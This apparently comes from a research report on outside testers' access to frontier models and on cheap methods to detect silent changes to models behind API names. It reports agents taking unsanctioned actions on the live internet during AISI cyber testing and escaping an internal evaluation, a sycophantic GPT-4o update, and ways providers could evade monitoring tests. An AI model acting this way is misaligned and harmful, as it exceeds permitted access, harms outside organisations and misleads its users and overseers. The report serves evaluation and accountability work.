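OpenAI named nine outside testers of GPT-5, including METR, AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They covered biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks, deception, and the automation of AI research. The record gives only the highest level of access that any of the nine had, so it doesn't establish that METR or AISI had the helpful-only version. OpenAI also supplied early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Since GPT-5, it has let METR and Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly pursue goals of their own, read models' reasoning traces. METR published its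 full report. OpenAI kept the final say over what its system card included about outside work.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also let government testers at AISI and CAISI examine safeguards directly, giving them several versions of safety classifiers and details of how these work and where they had failed before. Testers sometimes need the public product, because they can't find flaws in a model's protections if those protections are turned off. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released version. CAISI found two security flaws and combined them with another kind of attack that succeeded about half the time.

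AISI's access continued through 2026. In December it published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had built to be hard to break into. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards disabled, took control of the target systems in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* says the models lacked the guardrails against cyberattacks that the public versions have. Neither article makes clear whether AISI had weights without refusal training or the ordinary weights with the filters off. A company would need that information to work out how much of its own protection depends on OpenAI's filters.

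### Depth of access is a separate matter

Jacob Charnock and four colleagues propose three levels of access for external evaluators in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to test it.

Access Level 1 (AL1) gives evaluators black-box access, at least 20 business days, and minimal information, such as the system prompt and which dangerous topics the training data covered. Charnock and colleagues suggest this level for minor updates and low-risk models.

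AL2 adds grey-box access. Evaluators can fine-tune the model on their own data, change how it selects the next word, see the probabilities of possible next words and read the classifiers' responses. They also receive detailed accounts of the developer's testing methods. This level is for models much more capable than their predecessors.

AL3 adds white-box access. Evaluators can examine and change the model's internal states, inspect the classifiers directly and read full internal reports, and they have more than 20 business days. AL3 is meant for the largest jumps in capability, or for cases where the release decision depends on the result. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is feasible today, but found no case in which outside evaluators had tried white-box access on a closed model.

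AL1, the black-box access level, includes model checkpoints, helpful-only versions and the ability to turn off classifiers. The scale is therefore a better measure of how much someone can see of a model's internals than of whether they have the right version.

Suppose two laboratories want to check a developer's claim that its model can't help with a cyberattack. The first can inspect every internal state of the public model but has no other version. The second can only send prompts to the helpful-only version that the developer tested, but that is enough to rerun the developer's test immediately. The first laboratory can look for signs of hidden knowledge and may learn things the developer missed, but it would have to infer from those signs what the model would do if it cooperated. If it has permission to fine-tune the model, it might make something close to a helpful-only version, though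 the weights would differ from those behind the published score.

The first laboratory would do better at finding a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on a particular trigger. Charnock and colleagues point out that such flaws are very hard to find from outputs alone, even with full details of the training data. A regulator who asks for "more access" should therefore specify whether the evaluators need a different version of the model or deeper access to the one they have, since the developer could otherwise provide whichever helps least.

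In 2025, several companies fell short of AL1 for reasons other than depth of access. AL1 requires 20 business days, or four weeks, but Anthropic gave one week and OpenAI gave three. Google allowed more time, possibly enough, but the most permissive version it gave anyone was an ordinary preview with the filters off. xAI reported "more than 5 weeks", which would be the longest, but Charnock and colleagues found that no company appeared to have gone beyond 20 business days. They relied on public information, while xAI was answering a questionnaire, so both may be right about what they saw.

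*Frontier AI Auditing* uses a different scale, based on how much confidence an audit should give instead of what the auditors received. Its lowest level, AAL-1, represents the best of current practice. At AAL-2, auditors would see more private information and rely less on the company's statements. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, and only at the highest could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, such as providing a model that behaves more safely than the one it had tested.

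### The case for withholding these versions

Sharing a helpful-only model widely is risky for developers because it will help whoever is logged in. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses one to carry out a cyberattack. An honest evaluator could still lose a password or store dangerous outputs on a poorly secured laptop.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to sort the dangers of outside access into seven categories: model theft, reconstruction of a model's capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that persists. Google supported the project, which does not cover testing by government regulators. The paper is still useful because it separates risks that people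 often group together as "security".

The risk of weight theft is a strong reason to be careful with white-box access, because someone who can see enough of a model's internals may be able to reconstruct parts of it. It is a much weaker reason to deny evaluators a helpful-only version, which can stay on the developer's servers while they send it questions, as customers do with the public model. Stolen credentials are a larger worry for this kind of access, because they would let a thief use a model that doesn't refuse requests until the account was closed, though they wouldn't expose the weights.

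Companies also worry about trade secrets and staff time. Evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Staff must set up the accounts, monitor the systems and answer questions, often in the busiest weeks before a launch. The pressure to restrict access has probably grown. OpenAI encrypted the checkpoints for GPT-6 Astra and tightened the controls on who could reach them, even inside the company.

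A newer danger is that the models themselves can take harmful actions during testing. On 28 July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. It found that in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Of the 19 such actions it counted, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers disabled, took 2. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that neither model was commercially available in the configuration AISI used. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

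The AISI incident is the best evidence for caution, since it involved a government institute with expert staff and no bad intentions. But it doesn't show that these versions would be safer if only developers had them. The same month, OpenAI's agents broke out of one of the company's internal evaluations and got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models reached the systems of three organisations during the company's own evaluations, after a misconfiguration left an outside firm's test environment open to the internet. In all three incidents, the models had access to systems they shouldn't have, and the remedy is a properly isolated test network, whoever runs it. On 1 October, AISI published an account of the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work still to do.

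### How developers could share them more safely

Charnock and colleagues answer the other objections mostly with practices from other industries. Developers can host the model themselves so that the weights never leave their systems, and give each evaluator a temporary account that closes automatically and allows only the access the work requires. For the most sensitive material, they can screen evaluators, invite them on site and escort them. One staff member can manage the visit, and common standards would save both sides from negotiating every contract from scratch. More complex tools, such as secure enclaves that let someone run tests without seeing the protected material, are still awkward to use, partly because all parties have to be online at once.

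Most of these measures protect the weights and the company's secrets. They do less to prevent misuse, because the harm from a helpful-only model comes from its outputs, and legitimate tests involve requesting harmful ones. Developers would need to read evaluators' queries to detect misuse, yet several companies promise not to store them, so that developers can't train on the tests or see where an investigation is heading. Anthropic, Google, xAI and Z.ai all describe such arrangements. Developers therefore have difficulty fully protecting a test's independence while also fully monitoring for misuse. An independent party could hold the logs and open them only if it had grounds to suspect misuse, though evaluators would then have to trust another organisation.

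Charnock and colleagues also argue that companies often commission outside assessments voluntarily, so the benefits of wider access may outweigh its drawbacks. That doesn't quite follow, because a company that volunteers one week of access has shown only that one week was worth it. The better argument is that OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai report that they have already shared a helpful-only or base model with outsiders, which suggests that a developer can manage the risk of giving access to a small, vetted group.

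It doesn't suggest that the same arrangement could serve every university department that wants to check a system card. Each extra account adds a password that could be lost and a person to vet. For the most dangerous capabilities, the realistic choice is between a few trusted testers and none, so it matters a great deal who picks the testers and whether they can publish their findings.

### What an outsider can use instead

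Researchers without such access can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company's filters. They can study these models as deeply as they like and keep the same version indefinitely. By AISI's measurements, the best open-weight models are also getting closer to closed models in cybersecurity. Two leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

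This makes open-weight models good for developing tests and for estimating what attackers can already get without anyone's permission, but poor evidence about a particular closed model at the frontier. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while its successor succeeded in every completed run. A researcher who used a model several months behind the frontier in place of Astra could easily have concluded that the network was safe.

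The public model can also serve as a partial substitute. If it completes a dangerous task despite its safeguards, the researcher learns that it has the ability and that the safeguards didn't stop it. If it doesn't complete the task, the reasoning trace may help show whether it refused or tried and failed, but developers do not always share these traces in full.

Finally, the developer can tell the evaluator what its own tests found. OpenAI gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement takes little effort, exposes no dangerous version and lets people hold the company to account if it turns out to be false. But METR's tests set only a lower bound on the model's ability, so OpenAI could have made the statement truthfully even if its own tests of a helpful-only version had found much more ability. An attestation would be more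 useful if it included the version tested, the highest score and the number of answers that were refusals.

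## Model names whose underlying system changes

A researcher who needs only the public model can still test a different system from the one the developer evaluated, because providers change what runs behind a model name without changing the name. They announce some of these changes, make others without notice, and cause a few by accident. Someone who reruns a test months later needs to know whether the system has changed, and since 2025 several research groups have published inexpensive ways to check without internal access.

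### What can change between the name and the answer

The model name `gpt-4o` is an alias. When a researcher sends it a question, OpenAI's servers look up which snapshot the alias currently stands for. In the spring of 2026 that was `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, according to Ristea and Mavroudis, but OpenAI can point the alias to a different snapshot.

Routing software then picks the servers to handle the request. The choice may depend on the user's region, the type of account or how busy the servers are. A company testing an update can also send a small share of its users to the new version and the rest to the old one.

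The servers put the system prompt in front of the question. The company, or anyone inside it with the right access, can rewrite this prompt without changing the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of Grok with an altered system prompt. xAI attributed two of them to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

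Filters may check the question before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the researcher, and the provider can tighten or loosen them at any time.

The weights behind a model name may have changed. The provider may have trained the model further and loaded the new weights under the old name, or kept the same model but stored its weights at lower precision.

The serving software and the chips compute a probability for each possible next token, and the sampling code picks one. Providers update this software and move models between kinds of chip. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude on hardware from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, according to InfoQ (2025).

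Of all these layers, a pinned name at best fixes the alias target and the weights.

### A documented redirect

On 29 January 2026, Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, announced in its public changelog that requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 would now go to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. The new model has about twice as many weights, and Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe the two as entirely different models in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*.

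Customers who read the changelog would know to separate results from before and after that date. Others could miss the change, because the old name still worked without an error message and contains a version number that makes it look pinned. If a research paper gives the model name but not the test date, readers cannot tell which model it used.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT in April 2025 without announcing it beforehand. OpenAI describes what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On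 Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

In less than a week, the name "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT referred to the old model, the new model, the new model with an altered system prompt, and the old model again. Even before the launch, two people asking "GPT-4o" the same question could have reached different models, because OpenAI had given the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

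The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update were generally positive, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and relied on the evaluation and A/B test results. An outsider who reran the same tests on the new version would probably have found nothing wrong either. Knowing that the system has changed is therefore useful even when an old test gives the same score, because it is a reason to look for problems the test does not cover.

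Ristea and Mavroudis write that the update invalidated earlier evaluations of the model's persona and reasoning. That seems too strong, since OpenAI restored the previous version within days and its account covers only ChatGPT, not the dated model names in the API. The earlier updates are a bigger problem for evaluators. Between GPT-4o's launch in May 2024 and this episode, OpenAI released five major updates to the model in ChatGPT, focused on personality and helpfulness. OpenAI mentions public system cards only for "big new launches", so someone who relied on the original card in early 2025 was probably reading about a version several updates old.

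OpenAI did not announce the April update because it expected the effects to be subtle. It promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain their known limitations.

Missing version records also make harm harder to investigate. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and the European Commission and a group of US state attorneys general took action. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem.

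### Anthropic's serving faults

A provider may also change a system unintentionally and therefore without announcing it. Between August and early September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse.

The first bug sent requests to the wrong servers. InfoQ reports that it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second bug came from a change meant to make the model run faster. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the change occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so the answer to an English question might contain a Thai word, or code might contain obvious syntax errors. This bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The third bug began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed new code for choosing tokens.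 The code exposed a fault in the compiler, the program that prepares the model's calculations for Google's chips. This bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

User reports were confusing because each bug caused different symptoms on different hardware at different rates. The corrupted characters never appeared on third-party platforms, so a researcher using the same model through another company would not have seen them.

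A fault that affects only some requests is harder for an evaluator to notice than a new model. A group that sent 500 test questions to Sonnet 4 during the worst hour would have received about 80 affected answers, unmarked and mixed in with the rest. The average score might have dropped a little, and a rerun two weeks later would have given a different result for no visible reason.

Customers suspected that Anthropic was saving money by serving a weaker model at busy times. *Anthropic*, Willison's blog post about the episode, quotes the company's statement that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The detailed account of the bugs makes this believable, but customers could not check it because a deliberate downgrade and a routing bug could look the same to them.

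### OpenAI's backend fingerprints

Some of OpenAI's API responses include a field called `system_fingerprint`, a short code that OpenAI describes as identifying the backend configuration behind the response. OpenAI advises developers to treat a new code as a sign that the system has changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the code stays the same when the model name does. From 11 March to 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 responses from six OpenAI model names, 11,600 for each. They sent requests in batches of 100, all from one account at one US address. Every request used the same prompt, the same random seed and a temperature of 0, the setting at which a model should pick the most likely token every time. Since only the time differed between batches, any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

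| Name in the request | Distinct fingerprints | Share of responses with the commonest one |
|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | 37 | 18.8% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | 77 | 14.8% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 129 | 10.2% |
| `gpt-4o` | 137 | 10.4% |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 163 | 8.4% |
| `gpt-4.1` | 223 | 7.2% |

For every model name, the most common fingerprint appeared in less than a fifth of responses. If a name always led to one configuration with one fingerprint, that fingerprint would appear in all of them. The four dated names, which are supposed to stay fixed, had between 37 and 163 fingerprints each.

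These numbers do not prove that OpenAI changed any weights, because the company has never published exactly what goes into the fingerprint. If the fingerprint reflects each server's software release or chip type, a large company that is always upgrading part of its fleet would produce dozens of fingerprints even with identical weights on every machine.

The overlap between names gives some support to this explanation. The alias `gpt-4o` shared 121 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot, 94% of the snapshot's total, as one would expect if OpenAI was sending requests for both names to the same model. The alias `gpt-4.1` shared 156 with its own dated version. No two dated snapshots shared any fingerprints, however, so the fingerprint seems to depend partly on the snapshot and partly on something that changes much more often. A researcher might still learn something if a fingerprint from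 one snapshot's set appeared under another snapshot's name, but could infer very little from an unfamiliar fingerprint.

The study shows that outsiders can't use this field to tie a test result to one configuration. They will soon lose the field itself, because OpenAI has deprecated it and left it out of its newer Responses API. The study used a single account and address, so it doesn't show how much the configuration differs between customers or countries.

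### From benchmarks to cheaper tests

The other way to look for change is to study the answers themselves. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), an early and widely cited attempt by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared different versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. The main criticism from Chauvin and colleagues is that the versions were openly different. The comparison could measure how much a model's behaviour changed between releases, but it could not show that a provider had changed a system that was supposed to stay the same.

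The approach is also expensive, because each comparison takes thousands of queries. The DailyBench project ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, but its creator stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. To be affordable for years on hundreds of models, a monitoring method has to get more information from each request.

### Tracking token probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues look for changes to a model by examining the probabilities behind its answers. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, known as log-probabilities or logprobs. A small change in the weights may leave the chosen token the same but will usually shift these numbers.

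The numbers also wobble from batch to batch when nothing has changed. So the test asks whether two sets of readings differ by more than the usual wobble. It works as follows:

1. Send the model a single letter, "x", and ask for one token of output together with the top log-probabilities.
2. Repeat this several times to build up a reference, and do the same again later.
3. For each token *i*, average its log-probability in the earlier readings (*a*ᵢ) and in the later ones (*b*ᵢ). If a token is missing from a response, use the lowest value in that response.
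4. Average the absolute differences over all *n* tokens:

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

5. Mix all the readings together, split them at random into two groups and calculate *S* again. Do this many times. If random splits rarely give an *S* as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

Here is an invented example with two tokens and four readings from each period.

| | Token A | Token B |
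|---|---|---|
| Earlier readings | −0.50, −0.52, −0.49, −0.49 | −1.20, −1.18, −1.22, −1.20 |
| Later readings | −0.58, −0.60, −0.59, −0.63 | −1.04, −1.02, −1.06, −1.08 |

The average for token A moves from −0.50 to −0.60, a difference of 0.10, and the average for token B moves from −1.20 to −1.05, a difference of 0.15, so *S* is 0.125. There are 70 ways to divide eight readings into an earlier four and a later four. Only two give an *S* this large, the real division and the same division with the two groups swapped, because for each token every earlier reading lies on one side of every later one. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.03, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

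The probability of token A fell from about 61% to 55%. Eight answers with log-probabilities were enough to detect this drop, but someone who could see only which token the model picked would need about 1,100 answers from each period to have an 80% chance of noticing it.

To measure the method's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered variants of each of five open-weight models, with changes ranging from slight to heavy. They scored each test by its AUC, the chance that it gives a changed model a higher suspicion score than an unchanged one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, against 0.878 for a test based on algebra questions and 0.670 for one that compares the wording of answers. It could detect a single step of further training on one example. It could also detect the removal of about one weight in a thousand, whereas the wording comparison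 detected removal only when half the weights were gone. All the methods did poorly at detecting LoRA, a light form of training that changes the weights far less. The largest model tested had 8 billion weights, so the results are only a rough guide to how the test would do on a frontier model.

At GPT-4.1's prices, checking a model every hour for a year would cost 14 cents. The two alternatives would cost $332 and $146. But the method works only where the provider returns log-probabilities, which 23% of the reachable endpoints did on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. (An endpoint is one model as served by one provider.)

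Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure service had three of these in about 11 endpoint-years of monitoring. The other seven providers had 34 in about 31 endpoint-years. Almost all the suspected changes affected open-weight models, which users might have expected to be the most stable because their published weights stay the same.

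The true number of changes may be higher. To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if *S* rose above 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They would not have counted the change in the invented example, where *S* was 0.125.

They found no changes on OpenAI's own endpoints, including `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, which they tracked from June to December 2025. Ristea and Mavroudis later counted 129 fingerprints for that name in two months. The periods don't overlap, and the first study's threshold would have hidden small shifts, but together the results suggest that OpenAI's backend code can change often while the model's answers stay much the same.

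None of the suspected changes was confirmed. When the researchers asked four of the companies about earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

### Prompts where two answers are nearly tied

Most providers do not return log-probabilities, so Chauvin and colleagues developed a second method, B3IT, that needs only the text of the answer. It uses prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost equally probable.

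The reason near-ties are useful comes from how temperature works. A model gives each token a raw score, and if only two tokens matter and the first leads the second by a gap *d*, then at temperature *T* the model picks the first with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*))

With an exact tie, *d* is 0 and the model picks each token half the time, whatever the temperature. If a tiny change in the weights moves *d* to 0.01, *P* rises from 50% to only 50.25% at a temperature of 1, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%. If *d* had started at 2, a shift of 0.01 would make almost no difference at either temperature. Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this result: as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a tied prompt grows without limit, while the signal from any other prompt vanishes.

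Exact ties are easy to find in practice because computers round their numbers, though in theory they should almost never happen. The tester sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that get more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial APIs. The tester then records 50 answers to each chosen prompt as a reference and later sends the same prompts again. If an old token no longer appears or a new one does, the model has probably changed.

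Using too few later answers can produce false alarms. For a prompt with two equally likely tokens, three answers will all be the same a quarter of the time by chance, which would look like a change. With ten answers, this happens about 0.2% of the time. Chauvin and colleagues used three answers but averaged the results over five prompts, and on live systems they counted a change only if the difference lasted at least four days.

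On a set of altered models similar to the earlier one, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. When the only change was a single step of further training, B3IT's AUC was 0.87.

The researchers also checked 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One was Together AI's redirect of the old Mistral name. Together AI's own records confirm that change, which is rare for live detections in this field. Two others involved DeepSeek-V3-0324 on the hosts Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, shortly after Together AI had redirected that model to a newer version, so those hosts may have done the same. The eight changes amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate that log-probability tracking found. That could be because B3IT counted smaller changes, or because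 it ran for a short period in which several hosts were replacing old models.

B3IT doesn't work on every endpoint. A wider search of 131 endpoints found at least one usable prompt for between 73% and 78% of them, depending on how thorough the search was. The search left out the more expensive endpoints, so it provides little evidence about flagship models. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the tester could not see the first token. That could be a serious obstacle with frontier models, whose developers often withhold the full reasoning.

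### Comparing a host with the original weights

Log-probability tracking and B3IT compare a system's current outputs with its earlier ones. For an open-weight model, a tester can instead compare a host's version with the published weights, without any earlier records from the host. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test for catching hosts that quietly serve a cheaper or altered version.

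The tester runs the genuine model on a local machine, collects 100 answers to each of 100 ordinary questions, and sends each question to the host once. The tester then scores every answer by how unlikely its tokens are under the genuine model. At each position in an answer, the genuine model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens. For each question, the tester then finds where the host's score falls among the 100 local scores, as a number *r* between 0 (lower than all of them) and 1 (higher than all of them).

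If the host runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere, so over 100 questions the values of *r* should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it runs an altered model, they will tend to bunch up. A standard formula, the Cramér–von Mises statistic, measures how uneven they are. With the *n* values sorted from smallest to largest, it is

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎)²

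where (2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) is where the *i*-th value would lie if the spread were perfectly even. A large ω² means that the host's answers do not look like the genuine model's.

Zhu and colleagues tested detection on hosts that swap the model for only some requests. They report the chance of detection averaged over shares of swapped requests from none to all. When the altered model had a hidden system prompt meant to break its safety training, the average was between 0.86 and 0.90. For models stored with 4 bits per weight, it was between 0.39 and 0.64. For models stored with 8 bits, it was about 0.05 for two of the three models and 0.13 for the third. The test has a false-alarm rate of 5%, so 0.05 is no better than chance. A host could therefore use 8-bit weights with little risk of being detected by this test, though the effect on a safety result might be just as hard to detect.

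On live services, the test flagged Llama-3.2-3B in 96% of trials at one host, Nebius, and 99% at another, Novita. It flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service in only 19% of trials, while a competing test flagged it every time. The competing test was detecting a missing space at the start of each answer, and its rate fell to 21% when the space was restored.

Each test requires at most 3,000 tokens from the host, which costs very little. The larger expense is a machine that can run the genuine model and generate 10,000 answers locally. One graphics card was enough for small models. The method can't check closed models such as Claude or GPT-6, because outsiders don't have the weights.

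For closed models, a tester can use the developer's own API as the standard. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, audit resellers this way, using only text. They repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours and count how often it makes each choice, because models differ in what they choose most often, even when they are supposed to choose at random. Asking five such questions 50 times each was enough to tell 16 current models apart with high reliability, including models from the same family. For the four models they priced, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, after a one-time cost of up to $0.96 to record the official API's answers. A changed system prompt or sampling setting could produce the same test result as a swapped model, and for some models even minor changes were enough. The test also treats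 the official API as correct, so an honest reseller would look dishonest if the developer had changed the model since the recording.

### What these tests leave unknown

A test can show that a model's outputs have changed but not why, because new weights, a new system prompt and a new type of chip can all produce the same result. Many of the changes that the most sensitive tests can detect probably have no effect on safety. A host's move to new hardware would not justify discarding a developer's published results, though rerunning some of the tests would be sensible.

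A test that finds no change can also mislead. The letter "x" is harmless, so it would not trigger a filter for dangerous requests. If a relaxed classifier caused the drop in refusals in the invented M-1 example, log-probability tracking would probably have missed it, because the model behind the classifier would have stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues also point out that a provider could shorten its answers at busy times without affecting the first token. To detect changes in safeguards, a tester would have to include prompts that the safeguards are supposed to block.

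Apart from comparisons with published weights, all of these tests need a reference recorded earlier. A researcher who starts monitoring in October cannot tell whether the model changed in August. The most useful reference would come from the release candidate during the developer's own safety tests, but outsiders can rarely record one. The developer could record the log-probabilities for a few fixed prompts then and publish them with the system card. Readers would have to trust that the numbers came from the right checkpoint. The developer would also need to run the prompts on the same kind of servers as the public product, because a difference in hardware might look like a different model.

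A provider that wanted to hide a change could also defeat the tests. A request that contains only the letter "x" and asks for one token is easy to recognise, and the provider could answer it using the old model or a stored copy of the old numbers. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught would damage a company's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Zhu and colleagues use ordinary questions from real conversations to make their test harder to spot, but they have not tried it against a provider that knows exactly how it works.

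Ristea and Mavroudis suggest dividing the prompts into a public set, which anyone can use to repeat the check, and a secret set that changes over time. If the public prompts show no change and the secret ones do, the provider may have adapted to the public ones. The secret prompts would have to come from varied accounts and addresses and look like normal traffic. Ristea and Mavroudis accept that no set of prompts can catch a provider that has learned to recognise them. They see hardware attestation, in which the provider's chips certify what they are running, as the only stronger option.

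Providers can also make monitoring harder without meaning to. Between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. This broke monitoring checks that requested only one token through OpenRouter.

Detecting a change does not give researchers access to the earlier version. Suppose a researcher measures a model's refusals in February and a monitor detects a change in the model on 5 March. The researcher can run the same harmful requests again, and if the results differ, the change is a likely reason. But if the researcher later thinks of a better test, they can run it only on the current model, unless the provider still offers the February version under another name.

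## Retired models

A pinned version lets researchers return to the same model, but only until the provider stops running it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, stopped answering requests on 30 November 2026. OpenAI has set 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-5 and the released version of o3, although the notice that a customer quoted gave 10 December for GPT-5. After the shutdown, anyone who wants to try a new puzzle on the version of o3 that ARC Prize scored in April 2025 will need a special arrangement.

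### Four states of an old model

Some people can lose access to a model before others do, and the weights may still exist after everyone has lost access. A model can be in any of four states.

| State | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Served to all | Rerun the old test and try new ones | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Served to some | The same, if the provider lets them in | Gemini 2.5 Pro after 18 September 2026 |
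| Stored but not served | Ask the developer to run a test or restore access | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Deleted | Re-examine saved answers | Outsiders cannot tell |

A retired model looks the same to outsiders whether the developer stored or deleted it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that requests to a retired model return a "not found" error. They would return this error whether or not the file still existed. Google Cloud describes its retired models as "permanently deactivated", from which customers can infer that they have lost access, but not whether Google kept the weights.

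Saved answers can still settle some disputes. If the developer in the invented M-1 example had published its transcripts before deleting the model, the university group could use them to check whether the grading program had scored evasive half-answers as refusals. The transcripts would not show how M-1 would have responded to the same requests in six languages.

Some model names keep working after the developer retires the model. On 8 October 2026, Google deprecated Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash and announced that it was routing requests for them to newer models. A researcher who reran a test of Gemini 3.7 Flash the next day would have been testing Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rerouting is worse for research than an error message, because an error stops the experiment.

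### One model in two states

OpenAI scheduled GPT-4o to leave ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with no change to the API, according to gend.co's *OpenAI Retires Older GPT Models*, a consultancy's summary. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that OpenAI was due to withdraw one chat-only version, `chatgpt-4o-latest`, from the API three days later. Two dated snapshots of the full model will remain in the API until 14 January 2027, so for eleven months researchers studying how GPT-4o treated people in ChatGPT can query a model called GPT-4o, but not the chat version and not in ChatGPT's configuration.

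OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5.5 in October 2026, when it removed the model from ChatGPT and from Codex, its coding tool, but kept it in the API. In mid-November, OpenAI's list of API shutdowns still did not include the ordinary GPT-5.5, but it did include a cybersecurity preview of the model, with access due to end on 1 February 2027.

Whether a model is retired can also depend on the host. Anthropic's retirement dates cover only the platforms it operates, while Amazon Bedrock and Google's Claude service set their own. Dates may also differ within one company. A customer's forum post, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, reports a date of 20 October 2026 on one Google service and no date on another. Researchers who lose access to a model on one host can therefore look for it on another, though the new host's filters and serving software may change the results.

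A model may also stay in service while researchers lose the kind of access a study needs. OpenAI is closing the service that lets customers fine-tune its models. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never used it have been unable to start, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers won't be able to train new versions either. Researchers can still query GPT-4o, but an organisation that never used the service can't repeat an experiment that fine-tuned the model and measured how its refusals changed.

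Developers are also withdrawing sampling settings. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the API version it released in October 2026. Researchers who use earlier API versions can still change it, but only on models older than Claude 4.7. Google deprecated the same setting in July. This is a problem for B3IT, the cheap method of detecting changes from nearly tied answers, which depends on a temperature close to zero.

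### How long pinned versions last

The three companies' promises differ considerably. In the table, the lifespan of an OpenAI or Anthropic model starts on the date in its name, which may be slightly earlier than its release, while that of a Google model starts on its release date.

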